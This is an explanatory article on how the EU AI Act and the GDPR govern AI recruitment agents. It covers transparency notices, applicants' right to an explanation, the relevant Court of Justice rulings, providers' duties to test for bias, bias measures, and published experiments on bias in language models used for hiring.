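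Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to label certain content visibly. It covers text only when it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it doesn't cover letters to applicants. It could cover phone calls, because it also applies to deep fakes, which include realistic artificial audio that people would wrongly take to be authentic. A clone of a recruiter's voice would probably qualify, and an invented voice might too, since the Commission also counts people who could plausibly exist. An opening such as "I am an AI system calling for the employer" should satisfy both this duty and Article 50(1).

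The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, helps companies show that they comply with Article 50(2) and (4). The Commission expects companies that do not sign an approved code to explain their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the code's. The code does not cover Article 50(1), so signing it would not show that the recruitment agent properly informs people that they are dealing with an AI system.

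### Notices about high-risk systems

Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III high-risk systems that make decisions about people, or assist in making them, to inform those people that they are subject to the system. This duty applies even when an agent never speaks to the person it assesses, a case Article 50(1) does not cover. A bank whose agent scores loan applications would have to tell the applicants, even if a member of staff decides on every loan.

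Under recital 93, the notice should state the system's intended purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. The European Commission allows deployers to combine this notice with the Article 50 notice. Article 26(11) sets no deadline, but an employer should inform applicants before the agent ranks them, while they can still ask questions or withdraw.

People whom the agent finds online and passes over are also subject to the system. The GDPR separately requires an employer that collects someone's data from another source to inform them, normally within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. Few employers will want to notify 2,000 people they have passed over, but people who are not told that the system assessed them will not know to ask about it.

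Article 26(7) requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to a high-risk system before using it at the workplace. This would cover an agent that assigns shifts according to past behaviour or ranks staff for promotion. External applicants are not yet workers, so an agent that only recruits externally probably triggers Article 26(11) alone. If the employer also used it to fill posts internally, both paragraphs would apply.

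Neither notice is compulsory yet, because Article 26 will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027.

### The right to an explanation under Article 86

Article 86, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives an affected person the right to an explanation from a deployer that based a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, but an applicant who suspects discrimination does not have to prove it before asking.

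Rejection for a job should count as a significant effect. The GDPR uses the same wording, and its recital 71 gives automated recruitment without human intervention as an example.

The deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements. In hiring, this means explaining how much the employer relied on the agent and why it rejected the applicant. A rejected applicant should ask the employer, which will often need the software firm's help to answer.

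Recital 171 describes the right as applying to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, but Article 86 omits that word. On the Article's wording, an applicant still has the right when a recruiter contributed to the decision, as long as it was based partly on the agent's ranking. Article 86 sets no deadline for an answer, does not entitle the applicant to a new decision, and does not cover systems that qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption.

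### When does Article 86 take effect?

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus on AI did not explicitly postpone it. Article 113 sets that day as the general start date, and the amended version delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) likewise shows the general date as unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns against assuming a blanket postponement.

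The right to an explanation under Article 86 probably has little practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and a system becomes high-risk through Article 6, which is among the postponed rules. In addition, under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems released before the new start date only if the systems' designs change significantly on or after that date. Every recruitment agent now on the market was released before that date.

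A rejected applicant who relied on Article 86 today would probably lose, although no court appears to have decided the question. The applicant could point to the amended Act's new Article 4a, which lets providers of "high-risk AI systems" process sensitive data to detect bias. Recital 9 makes clear that they can do so before the high-risk rules start, so the legislators evidently thought that a system could be high-risk in some sense before Article 6 applied. But Article 4a gives companies a permission to help them prepare, which is a weaker basis for imposing a duty on them.

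Even after December 2027, an employer using an unchanged agent released before that date could argue that it owes no explanation because of the grace period in Article 111(2). The European Commission confirms that this grace period does not extend to Article 50, but does not mention Article 86.

### What the GDPR already gives applicants

The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rights over automated decisions intact. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic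 involved".

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to get around the word "solely" by having a person approve each result. A lender refused a woman in Germany a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only produced scores and that its customers made the decisions.

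The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would be left without an explanation, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

*SCHUFA* concerned two separate companies, but its reasoning seems at least as strong when one employer controls both the ranking and the final decision. Article 22 therefore probably applies to the 395 applicants whose applications the recruiter in our example never opened. The employer would then have to show, for example, that automated selection was necessary. The EU's data protection authorities have accepted that it can be necessary when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but this is much harder to argue for 400.

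In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The complexity of the process does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

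The Court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. Article 86 of the AI Act contains no such procedure, so applicants may have to wait while employers and software firms argue about secrecy.

| | GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Applies if the decision is in effect fully automated | Can apply even if a person makes the decision |
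| Systems covered | Any that process personal data | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| What the person learns | How the system used their data to reach the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Deadline | One month, which can be extended by two | None |
| Review by a person | Yes, if the decision relied on a contract or consent | No |
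| Status in December 2026 | Applies | Formally applies, but probably with little effect yet |

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. It therefore matters most when a recruiter has genuinely considered the application with the agent's help, because the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions do not cover that case. An applicant cannot know in advance how involved the recruiter was, so it makes sense to request an explanation under both laws.

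People can also make an ordinary access request under Article 15 of the GDPR to obtain a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, even if no automated decision was involved. Personal data includes a person's score, or a note that an applicant has 18 months of experience.

### Has Article 22 of the GDPR changed?

Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed so far. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act, but the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate bill, also called the Digital Omnibus. That bill would make it easier to use automated decisions for contracts, even where a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

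The member states seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22, which an early draft of their position appeared to drop, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced, and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. The present Article 22 and both rulings stand until those negotiations produce a law.

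EDRi reports that the Commission's proposal would let organisations refuse or charge for an access request that is not exclusively about data protection. An applicant who wants her score to prove discrimination might then not receive it.

### One applicant, from first message to rejection

Suppose the earlier example of the warehouse supervisor job happens in early 2028, with an agent released after the high-risk rules started. This time the agent finds the applicant online and invites her to apply. As before, she has led a team for four years, but the agent credits her with only 18 months because another company's software lost a column of her CV.

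| When | What she should learn | Who is responsible | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | She is dealing with an AI agent acting for the employer | Software firm | Article 50(1) and (5), with the guidelines |
| First message | Where the employer got her data and how it will use it | Employer | GDPR Article 14 |
| Before the ranking | A high-risk system will help to select candidates, and she can ask for an explanation | Employer | Article 26(11), with recital 93 |
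| Rejection | The result; neither law requires reasons at this point | Employer | None |
| After she asks | The agent's role and the main elements of the decision | Employer | Article 86 or GDPR Article 15 |

If the same thing happened in December 2026, she would still be entitled to both parts of the first message and could use the GDPR after her rejection, but she would have no right to the Article 26(11) notice.

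Many employers would answer her request with something like "We use AI to support our recruiters, and other candidates were a closer match." This mentions AI but does not explain its role, and it gives no element of the decision that she could check. A sufficient explanation could be quite short:

> An AI agent scored all 400 applications and proposed five people for interview. A recruiter approved its list without opening your application. You scored 41 out of 100, and the lowest score on the list was 66. The main reason was leadership experience, which was worth 40 points. We asked for three years. The agent found 18 months in your CV and gave you 8 points. With three years, you would have received all 40 points and been on the list. If we have this wrong, you can reply and a recruiter will look at your application.

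The applicant can spot the mistake immediately from the figure of 18 months, the most useful part of the letter, although nobody at the company knows about the lost column. If the letter had given only "insufficient leadership experience" as the reason, she might have assumed that the employer wanted more than four years. With the missing experience, her score would rise from 41 to 73, so the error kept her from getting an interview.

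Article 86 requires employers to explain two things, one of which is the agent's role in the decision. Employers may dislike the second sentence, but writing "a recruiter made the final decision" instead would misrepresent that role. The offer to look again goes beyond Article 86. However, the GDPR requires the employer to offer human intervention if the decision was in effect automated and the employer justified this as necessary for a contract.

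### Can a decision with dozens of steps have "main elements"?

The agent may have made 30 tool calls to assess this applicant. Most of them, such as opening her files, are of no use to her in an explanation. A list of all 30 would not be a good explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Article 86 similarly requires only the main elements of the decision, and the most sensible way to identify them is to ask which findings, if different, would have changed the result.

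This is easy in her case because one finding made the difference, but it is harder when two findings matter together. Suppose an applicant has too little leadership experience and no forklift licence, and would have to fix both to reach the shortlist. Changing either finding alone makes no difference, so a firm that tested only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The firm also has to test pairs, and ten findings make 45 pairs. Software can do this quickly, at least for the few applicants who ask.

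An early step can also affect the steps that follow. For example, an agent may find a search result about another company's fraud, wrongly link it to an applicant's former employer, and then score the rest of the application lower. Those scores would look like separate reasons for rejection, although they all came from one search result. The explanation should mention that result, because the applicant can easily show that it is about a different company.

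Sometimes chance is a main element of the decision. If the employer reruns the ranking ten times and the applicant reaches the shortlist in four, there may be no good reason why she was rejected. The employer should tell her so, because presenting the most plausible finding as the cause would be misleading.

The most difficult case is an agent that reads all the CVs together and ranks them without scoring separate criteria. The employer can still edit a CV and see whether its position changes, but has to guess which edits to try. The employer can also ask the model for its reasons, but the answer may not reflect what determined the ranking. A software firm that wants its customers to be able to answer Article 86 requests should therefore have the agent record a finding and a score for each criterion.

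No court has yet decided how much detail Article 86 requires. The Court of Justice refused to accept complexity as an excuse under the GDPR, and it is unlikely to accept it under a law written specifically for AI. An employer that cannot work out why its agent rejected someone could have a recruiter assess the application from scratch. The applicant would then get a new decision with reasons that a person can state and defend, although the first decision would remain unexplained.

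## What must the provider do about bias?

An explanation can show an applicant that the agent misread her CV, but not that it shortlists women less often than men. To find that out, someone must compare the results of many applicants. The AI Act gives this task mainly to the provider, who must look for bias before releasing the agent. Most of the rules are in Articles 9, 10 and 15, which apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 4a, which lets companies use sensitive data to look for bias, already applies.

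### Which biases does the Act cover?

The Act does not define bias, but Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine their data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. An agent that prefers licensed drivers for a forklift job is biased in a statistical sense, but not in any of these ways.

EU equality law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify such a rule if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Neither kind requires intent, so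 an employer cannot defend itself by showing that nobody told the agent to prefer men.

If the recruitment agent scores identical CVs differently depending on whether the name is Anna or Fatima, that is probably direct discrimination, because the name stands in for ethnic origin. If its instructions favour uninterrupted careers, that is probably indirect discrimination against women, who take more parental leave. But penalising a gap because it was maternity leave would probably be direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (C-177/88), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination.

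The difference matters to the software firm because an employer may be able to justify indirect discrimination, but only for a particular job. A preference for short commutes might be justified for an on-call engineer but not for an accountant. A firm that sells one agent for every kind of vacancy can't know in advance whether a criterion like this will be justified, so it should let employers switch it off.

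The EU's equality directives prohibit discrimination based on ethnic origin in work, education, health care and access to services, but they prohibit age discrimination only in work and training, although many member states go further. An agent that rates borrowers lower because they are 70 may therefore not breach any directive. The provider must still examine that bias under Article 10(2)(f) if it is likely to harm fundamental rights, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits age discrimination in general terms.

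### What Article 10 requires of data

Article 10 covers *training data*, which developers use to fit a model, *validation data*, which they use to tune it, and *testing data*, which they use to check the finished system. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) sets out what the provider must consider, including where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and whether there is enough of it. The provider must also examine the data for bias, take measures to "detect, prevent and mitigate" that bias under point (g), and identify gaps in the data under point (h).

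Point (d) requires the provider to state its assumptions about what the data measure. If the software firm tests the agent by comparing its shortlists with those of experienced recruiters, the firm is assuming that recruiters' choices measure suitability. If those recruiters undervalued women, an agent that copied them exactly would get a perfect score while repeating their bias.

Under Article 10(3), data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. If 5 per cent of applicants are over 60, a representative sample of 400 CVs would include only 20 from this group, too few to detect anything but a very large difference between them and other applicants. The firm can add a second set of only older applicants' CVs, because Article 10(3) allows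 several data sets to meet the requirement together.

Article 10(4) requires data to reflect the place and setting in which the system will be used. Tests on British CVs would provide little evidence of how an agent ranks warehouse staff in Lyon, where qualifications and job titles differ and more applicants include a photograph.

### What if the software firm trains nothing?

These rules suit a company that trains its own model. The software firm pays to use another company's model and has never seen its training text. The model company must give the firm documentation and, under Article 53(1)(d) in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, publish a summary of its training content. The firm probably can't tell from either whether the model underrates women's CVs.

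Under Article 10(6), if a high-risk system is developed without "techniques involving the training of AI models", the data rules apply only to its testing data. The Digital Omnibus on AI updated the paragraph's cross-references but did not change this exception or explain it in the recitals. It is unclear whether the exception covers a firm that builds on a model someone else has trained, and there are at least three ways to read it.

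| Data | If only the firm's own training matters | If any training matters | If the rules follow the data the firm uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text used to train the language model | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Sample CVs used to improve the agent's instructions | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| CVs used for the final test | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| CVs and web pages the agent reads in use | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

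The first reading relies on the word "development". The firm develops the agent by writing instructions and connecting tools, which involves no training. This reading is practical because the firm would have to check only data it can see. But it would let a company escape most of Article 10 by buying a model instead of training one, even though applicants face the same risk.

On the second reading, a language model is a product of training, so any agent that contains one falls outside the exception. The exception would then cover systems that reason over rules or knowledge written by people, which the Act's definition of an AI system also includes. This fits the wording of Article 10(1), which refers to systems that "make use of" training techniques. But the firm could not comply. It does not have the billions of pages the model was trained on, so it cannot examine them, and it is hard to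 say what would make them representative of applicants for a warehouse job.

Under the third reading, the agent does use a trained model, but the firm's duties cover only the data sets the firm itself uses. The basis for this is the end of Article 10(1), which applies the quality criteria "whenever such data sets are used". Those words do not specify who must be using the data sets, so the argument is not conclusive. This still seems the best reading, because it holds the firm responsible for its own choices and leaves the model's training data to the separate rules for model companies. No court has decided the question, and a cautious firm should at least manage its sample CVs as carefully as its final test.

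Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples) would take the firm outside the exception under any interpretation. A firm that fine-tunes a model to make it fairer would therefore take on more duties than one that leaves the model's biases alone. This gives firms an incentive not to correct bias, although the extra duties are reasonable in themselves because badly chosen examples can add bias.

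Examining testing data for bias means checking that the test is fair, for example that it includes enough older applicants, but an agent can still perform badly on a fair test. This limit of the exception matters more than the choice between readings. Under any reading, Article 10 also doesn't cover the search results and web pages an agent collects while running, which may be the source of the bias. The firm has to turn to Articles 9 and 15 for both problems.

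### Risk management and feedback loops

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them to an acceptable level. This duty applies whatever the source of the risk, so it covers bias from the language model, the instructions or a search service. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent's provider must obtain the model company's documentation and account for the model's known limitations when identifying and reducing risks.

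Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. The firm should therefore decide, before it sees the results, how large a gap between men and women would delay the agent's release. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever gap it finds. A draft standard on the website of the British standards body BSI, apparently the one on risk management, would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but would not specify acceptable levels.

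Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate the risk of *feedback loops* or reduce it as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must also deal with any loops that remain.

An agent's language model normally stays the same between updates, but the agent may keep notes. A hiring agent, for example, might record which applicants did well at interview and look for similar people next time. If it mostly shortlisted men at first, most of the successes it records will be men, and it will have little evidence about the women it rejected. Nannini and colleagues regard accumulating memory as a form of adaptiveness. It would also make sense to treat it as learning under Article 15(4), because the effect on applicants is the same as if the model had changed.

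Some feedback loops involve no learning. The agent might save its scores in the employer's applicant database and read them when the same people apply for another job. Article 15(4) may not cover this, but the risk still falls under Article 9. The firm could stop the agent from reading its old scores. It could also have recruiters assess a few randomly chosen applicants whom the agent ranked low, to check whether the agent was rejecting good candidates.

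### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare how the agent treats different groups, the firm has to know who belongs to each group. Sex and age are easier, because they are not among the special categories of personal data that the GDPR generally forbids companies to process. Those categories include ethnic origin, religion, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation, according to the notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. Guessing applicants' ethnic origin from their names probably also counts as processing such data, since the Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that the protection extends to data that reveal such information indirectly.

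Under Article 10(5), the original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. For example, an employer can now use this data to check whether the agent's results are biased among its own applicants, and the company that trained the language model can also use such data to check for bias.

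The processing must be strictly necessary, and everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions in addition to the GDPR:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work effectively;
- technical limits prevent other uses, and the data have state-of-the-art protection, including pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access;
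- no other party receives or can access the data;
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Article 10 will itself require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, and the permission in Article 4a supports that duty. Article 4a expressly creates no such duty for others.

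The EU's data protection authorities were wary of the extension. In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, they asked the legislators to keep the test of strict necessity, define the scope clearly and require robust safeguards, according to National Law Review's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026). Their concern is understandable because a database of applicants' religions or illnesses could seriously harm them if someone stole or misused it.

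The legislators replied in recital 9 that bias can also result from what deployers do, and can arise in systems that are not high-risk. Their example was tools that assess applications for permits or licences, where bias could keep some groups from using public services. The final text keeps the strict necessity requirement and applies the same six conditions to everyone. The authorities got less of what they wanted on scope, since almost any company that develops or uses AI can rely on Article 4a, subject only to the purpose and the conditions.

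Two of the conditions cause difficulties for agents. The first means that the firm should usually start with invented CVs. It can give the agent pairs of CVs that are identical except for a name or a mention of a disability, and compare the scores. This method is better at revealing direct discrimination than indirect discrimination, which depends on how real people's careers differ. The firm would therefore have a stronger case for using real data to test for indirect discrimination.

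The fourth condition is harder to meet because, when the agent reads a CV that mentions an illness, the firm sends that text to the model company. The GDPR does not count a company that processes data on another's behalf as a "third party", but Article 4a says "other parties", which could be broader. It is safer to keep the sensitive information out of the agent's reach. The firm can let the agent rank the CVs, then match the results to a separate, protected list of applicants' ethnic origins. If the employer holds that list, it could give the firm only the totals for each group, provided nobody could identify an individual from them.

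The standards may not resolve such questions. Davenport, who convenes the group drafting the standards on data and bias, explained in June 2025 that the old Article 10(5) was not being standardised because it was a conditional permission, not a requirement, and because the committee lacked the knowledge to specify what "strictly necessary" means.

### Measuring the gap between two groups

One common measure is the *selection rate ratio*, which divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's:

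> selection rate ratio = (women shortlisted ÷ women who applied) ÷ (men shortlisted ÷ men who applied)

Suppose the agent shortlists 120 of 600 men and 56 of 400 women over several vacancies. The rates are 20 per cent and 14 per cent, so the ratio is 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70 and the gap is 6 percentage points. At the men's rate, the agent would have shortlisted 80 women, 24 more than it did.

Some of this gap could be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 600 + 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 400), or about 2.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.7 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with no gap, but are consistent with either a small gap or a large one. The equivalent interval for the ratio is about 0.52 to 0.94.

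Results from a single vacancy usually reveal very little about bias, so the firm has to combine results from many vacancies. If 240 men and 160 women apply and the agent shortlists four men and one woman, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.38. If it shortlists three men and two women instead, the ratio is exactly 1.

Combining results from different types of job can also mislead. The same totals would result if 450 men and 150 women applied for jobs with a 24 per cent shortlisting rate, while 150 men and 250 women applied for jobs with an 8 per cent rate. Men and women would have the same chance of being shortlisted in each type of job, but the overall ratio would still be 0.70. The firm should therefore also compare the rates within each type of job.

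The selection rate ratio ignores whether applicants are suitable. A second measure compares only suitable applicants, using each group's *true positive rate*, the share of its suitable members that the agent shortlists:

> difference in true positive rates = (suitable men shortlisted ÷ all suitable men) − (suitable women shortlisted ÷ all suitable women)

Suppose a panel of recruiters reads all 1,000 applications and judges 200 men and 100 women suitable. The agent shortlisted 110 of those men (55 per cent) and 50 of those women (50 per cent), a difference of 5 points. Most of the original gap now seems to come from the panel judging a third of the men but only a quarter of the women suitable. With so few suitable applicants, however, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 17 points, so the provider still can't tell whether the agent treats suitable women worse than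 suitable men.

This measure depends on the panel judging candidates fairly. If the recruiters wrongly judged some women unsuitable, the calculation leaves those women out and makes the agent look better than it is. The firm should report both measures, because a low selection rate ratio can reveal a disadvantage that needs explaining, and the true positive rates help to test one possible explanation.

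### Is a ratio of 0.70 unlawful?

The AI Act sets no numerical threshold for bias. Software for testing AI often uses a threshold of 0.8, which comes from the American "four-fifths rule". Under 1978 US federal guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.70 would fail this test and 0.85 would pass, but the test is not part of EU law, and passing it does not prove that an agent complies with that law.

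The Court of Justice has not set a fixed figure for how large a gap between groups must be to indicate discrimination. *Seymour-Smith* (C-167/97), decided in 1999, concerned a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought these figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period.

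An agent used for thousands of vacancies could easily produce a small, persistent gap, so the firm should not treat 0.8 as a pass mark when it sets its thresholds under Article 9. It would do better to choose a figure at which it must investigate, and a stricter one at which it will not release the agent without a good explanation.

### Why the whole sequence must be tested

The recruitment agent can disadvantage women when it searches for candidates, ranks them or books interviews. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are qualified for a type of job, and women are nine-tenths as likely as men to pass each stage.

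| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ranking | 200 of 500 (40%) | 162 of 450 (36%) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Interview booked | 100 of 200 (50%) | 73 of 162 (45%) | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. A firm that tested only the ranking would report 0.90 and miss most of the disadvantage. The whole sequence would fail the four-fifths rule even though every stage would pass it.

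The firm still needs the figures for each stage to know where to look for the cause, and because the overall ratio can hide a problem. If women had a ratio of 0.8 in the search and 1.25 in the ranking, the overall ratio would be 1, but this would not help the qualified women whom the search had missed.

The search stage is the hardest to measure because nobody has applied yet, so there is no pool of applicants from which to calculate a selection rate. The firm could invent several hundred profiles, place them in a copy of a job board and record which ones the agent finds. The testing data would then include the job board and the replies from other tools as well as CVs. The firm should then test the ranking stage on the agent's search results, because a ranking that treats men and women equally on a balanced set of CVs may not do so with the people the search finds.

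### The draft standard on bias

A European standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, is meant to help providers meet these duties. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it covers how to assess and treat bias in data and bias from algorithmic factors, such as design choices. Nannini and colleagues report that a related draft on data set quality, prEN 18284, should refer to prEN 18283 for the duties in Article 10(2)(f) and (g).

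The draft standard's scope covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want, judged by their own specification of the system. But discrimination can be unlawful even when a company wants it. For example, an employer might specify "recent graduates" and get the young shortlist it wanted. A firm that followed the standard would still need to check whether its specification was discriminatory.

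Davenport describes the draft's June 2025 outline, which had sections on assessing bias, reducing bias in raw data and labels, and reducing the effects of that bias. The last section would be the most useful to a firm that cannot change the model's training data. The entry on measures of bias carried the note "help welcomed", so the choice of measures was evidently unsettled at the time.

The draft is also late. In February 2026, ETUC reported that the drafters planned to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry in which national standards bodies comment and vote. It was still under development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. DIN lists an English draft dated November 2026 but gives no dates for the enquiry.

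The draft standard on quality management failed to get enough votes at its enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, although the final standard was out by July. An exceptional procedure lets six of the most delayed drafts skip the final vote if they pass their enquiry. In that case, CEN and CENELEC will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). This saves time, but a firm might have to follow a first version with known faults.

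According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard gives the firm a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the Official Journal.

Meanwhile, the firm could consult CEN and CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). It covers classification (sorting cases into groups) and regression (predicting a number), so parts of it may suit an agent that accepts, rejects or scores applicants, but it was not written for agents that search the web and write emails. *Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, points out that such documents are technical specifications, not standards.

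### What can the firm change?

The firm cannot remove a bias from another company's model, but it controls much of the model's input and what happens to its output.

| Change to the agent | Problem it could reduce | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hide names, photographs and dates of birth | Different scores for identical CVs | Schools, clubs and career dates that reveal the same facts |
| Delete an instruction to prefer uninterrupted careers | A penalty for parental leave | The model's own tendency to mark down gaps |
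| Calculate years of experience with ordinary software | Inconsistent readings of similar careers | Errors in the text the software receives |
| Stop searching for "recent graduates" | Exclusion of older candidates | Bias in the search service's own results |
| Use a different language model | Biases specific to the first model | Biases that both models share, and new ones |

The firm needs to test each change it makes to reduce bias, because the change may not work. For example, after names are hidden, a CV can still indicate the applicant's sex by mentioning a women's football team, or their age by listing a degree from 1985. The firm also needs to store the hidden information separately and securely so it can measure whether hiding it made any difference.

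It is safer for the firm to change the criterion that causes the gap. It should not simply add points to women's scores until the ratio reaches 1. Treating individual applicants differently because of their sex is normally direct discrimination, and EU law allows positive action only within limits. In *Kalanke* (C-450/93), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women in fields where they were underrepresented. Article 4a lets companies process sensitive data to correct bias but does not create an exception to equality law.

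The firm will probably try several versions of its instructions and keep the one with the smallest gap. That version may have done well partly by chance, so the firm should check it on CVs it did not use while making changes. The June 2025 outline of the data standard included a section on keeping testing data independent.

The model company can undo all this work by updating its model. In the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires, the firm can ask for advance notice of updates and continued access to the version it tested. The firm should still repeat the whole test with each new version. If it can't fix a serious gap, it can stop offering the ranking function and sell the agent only for searching or scheduling, as long as those functions pass their own tests.

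## How biased are language models and agents in high-stakes decisions?

A firm testing its recruitment agent for bias can compare its results with a growing number of published experiments. Most of these give a language model one CV, loan file or patient record and collect one answer. In recent hiring tests, applicants who differ only in name usually fare almost equally, and any gap tends to favour Black and female applicants. Realistic instructions can widen the gap considerably. Researchers know much less about agents that search, use tools and act over many steps.

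### How a paired test works

Most of the experiments use pairs of files that are identical except for a name or another sign of the person's group, a method economists developed to test human employers. If the answers favour one group more often, that sign must be the cause.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 24,024 such pairs to each of 14 models and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited only the applicant with a typically white name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. The field experiment they based their design on found a 1.6-point gap among human recruiters at large US companies.

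A paired test reveals little about indirect discrimination, because both files contain the same schools, postcode and career breaks. Researchers can address this by varying one of these proxies instead of the name. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) pairs real US mortgage applications with a mostly minority neighbourhood and a matched, mostly white one, and compares four open models' decisions and reasons for refusal. It uses only applications that lenders had denied, so it cannot measure the gap among ordinary borrowers.

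The test also misses unequal error rates. If a model misreads foreign qualifications, it will equally underrate both copies of a CV that lists one. Because the researchers supply the file, the test cannot show whether an agent would look up different things about different people.

Names are also an imprecise signal. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked two language models about the names used in their *AgentFairBench* test. One model assumed that the people with Hispanic names were foreign-born in 70 per cent of ratings and the other in 100 per cent, compared with at most 10 per cent for the Black and white names. A gap in results for the Hispanic names could therefore reflect assumed immigration status.

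*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used data on real applicants, which can reveal patterns that invented pairs cannot. It examined applications screened by pymetrics, a company whose assessments predate current language models, and found adverse impact against Black and Asian applicants when it analyzed each position separately. Grouping the positions by occupation hid almost all of this impact, except in architecture and engineering.

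### Hiring

Gao and colleagues' results depend heavily on the model. A positive figure in the table is the number of percentage points by which the model favoured white or male applicants.

| Model | Released | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |

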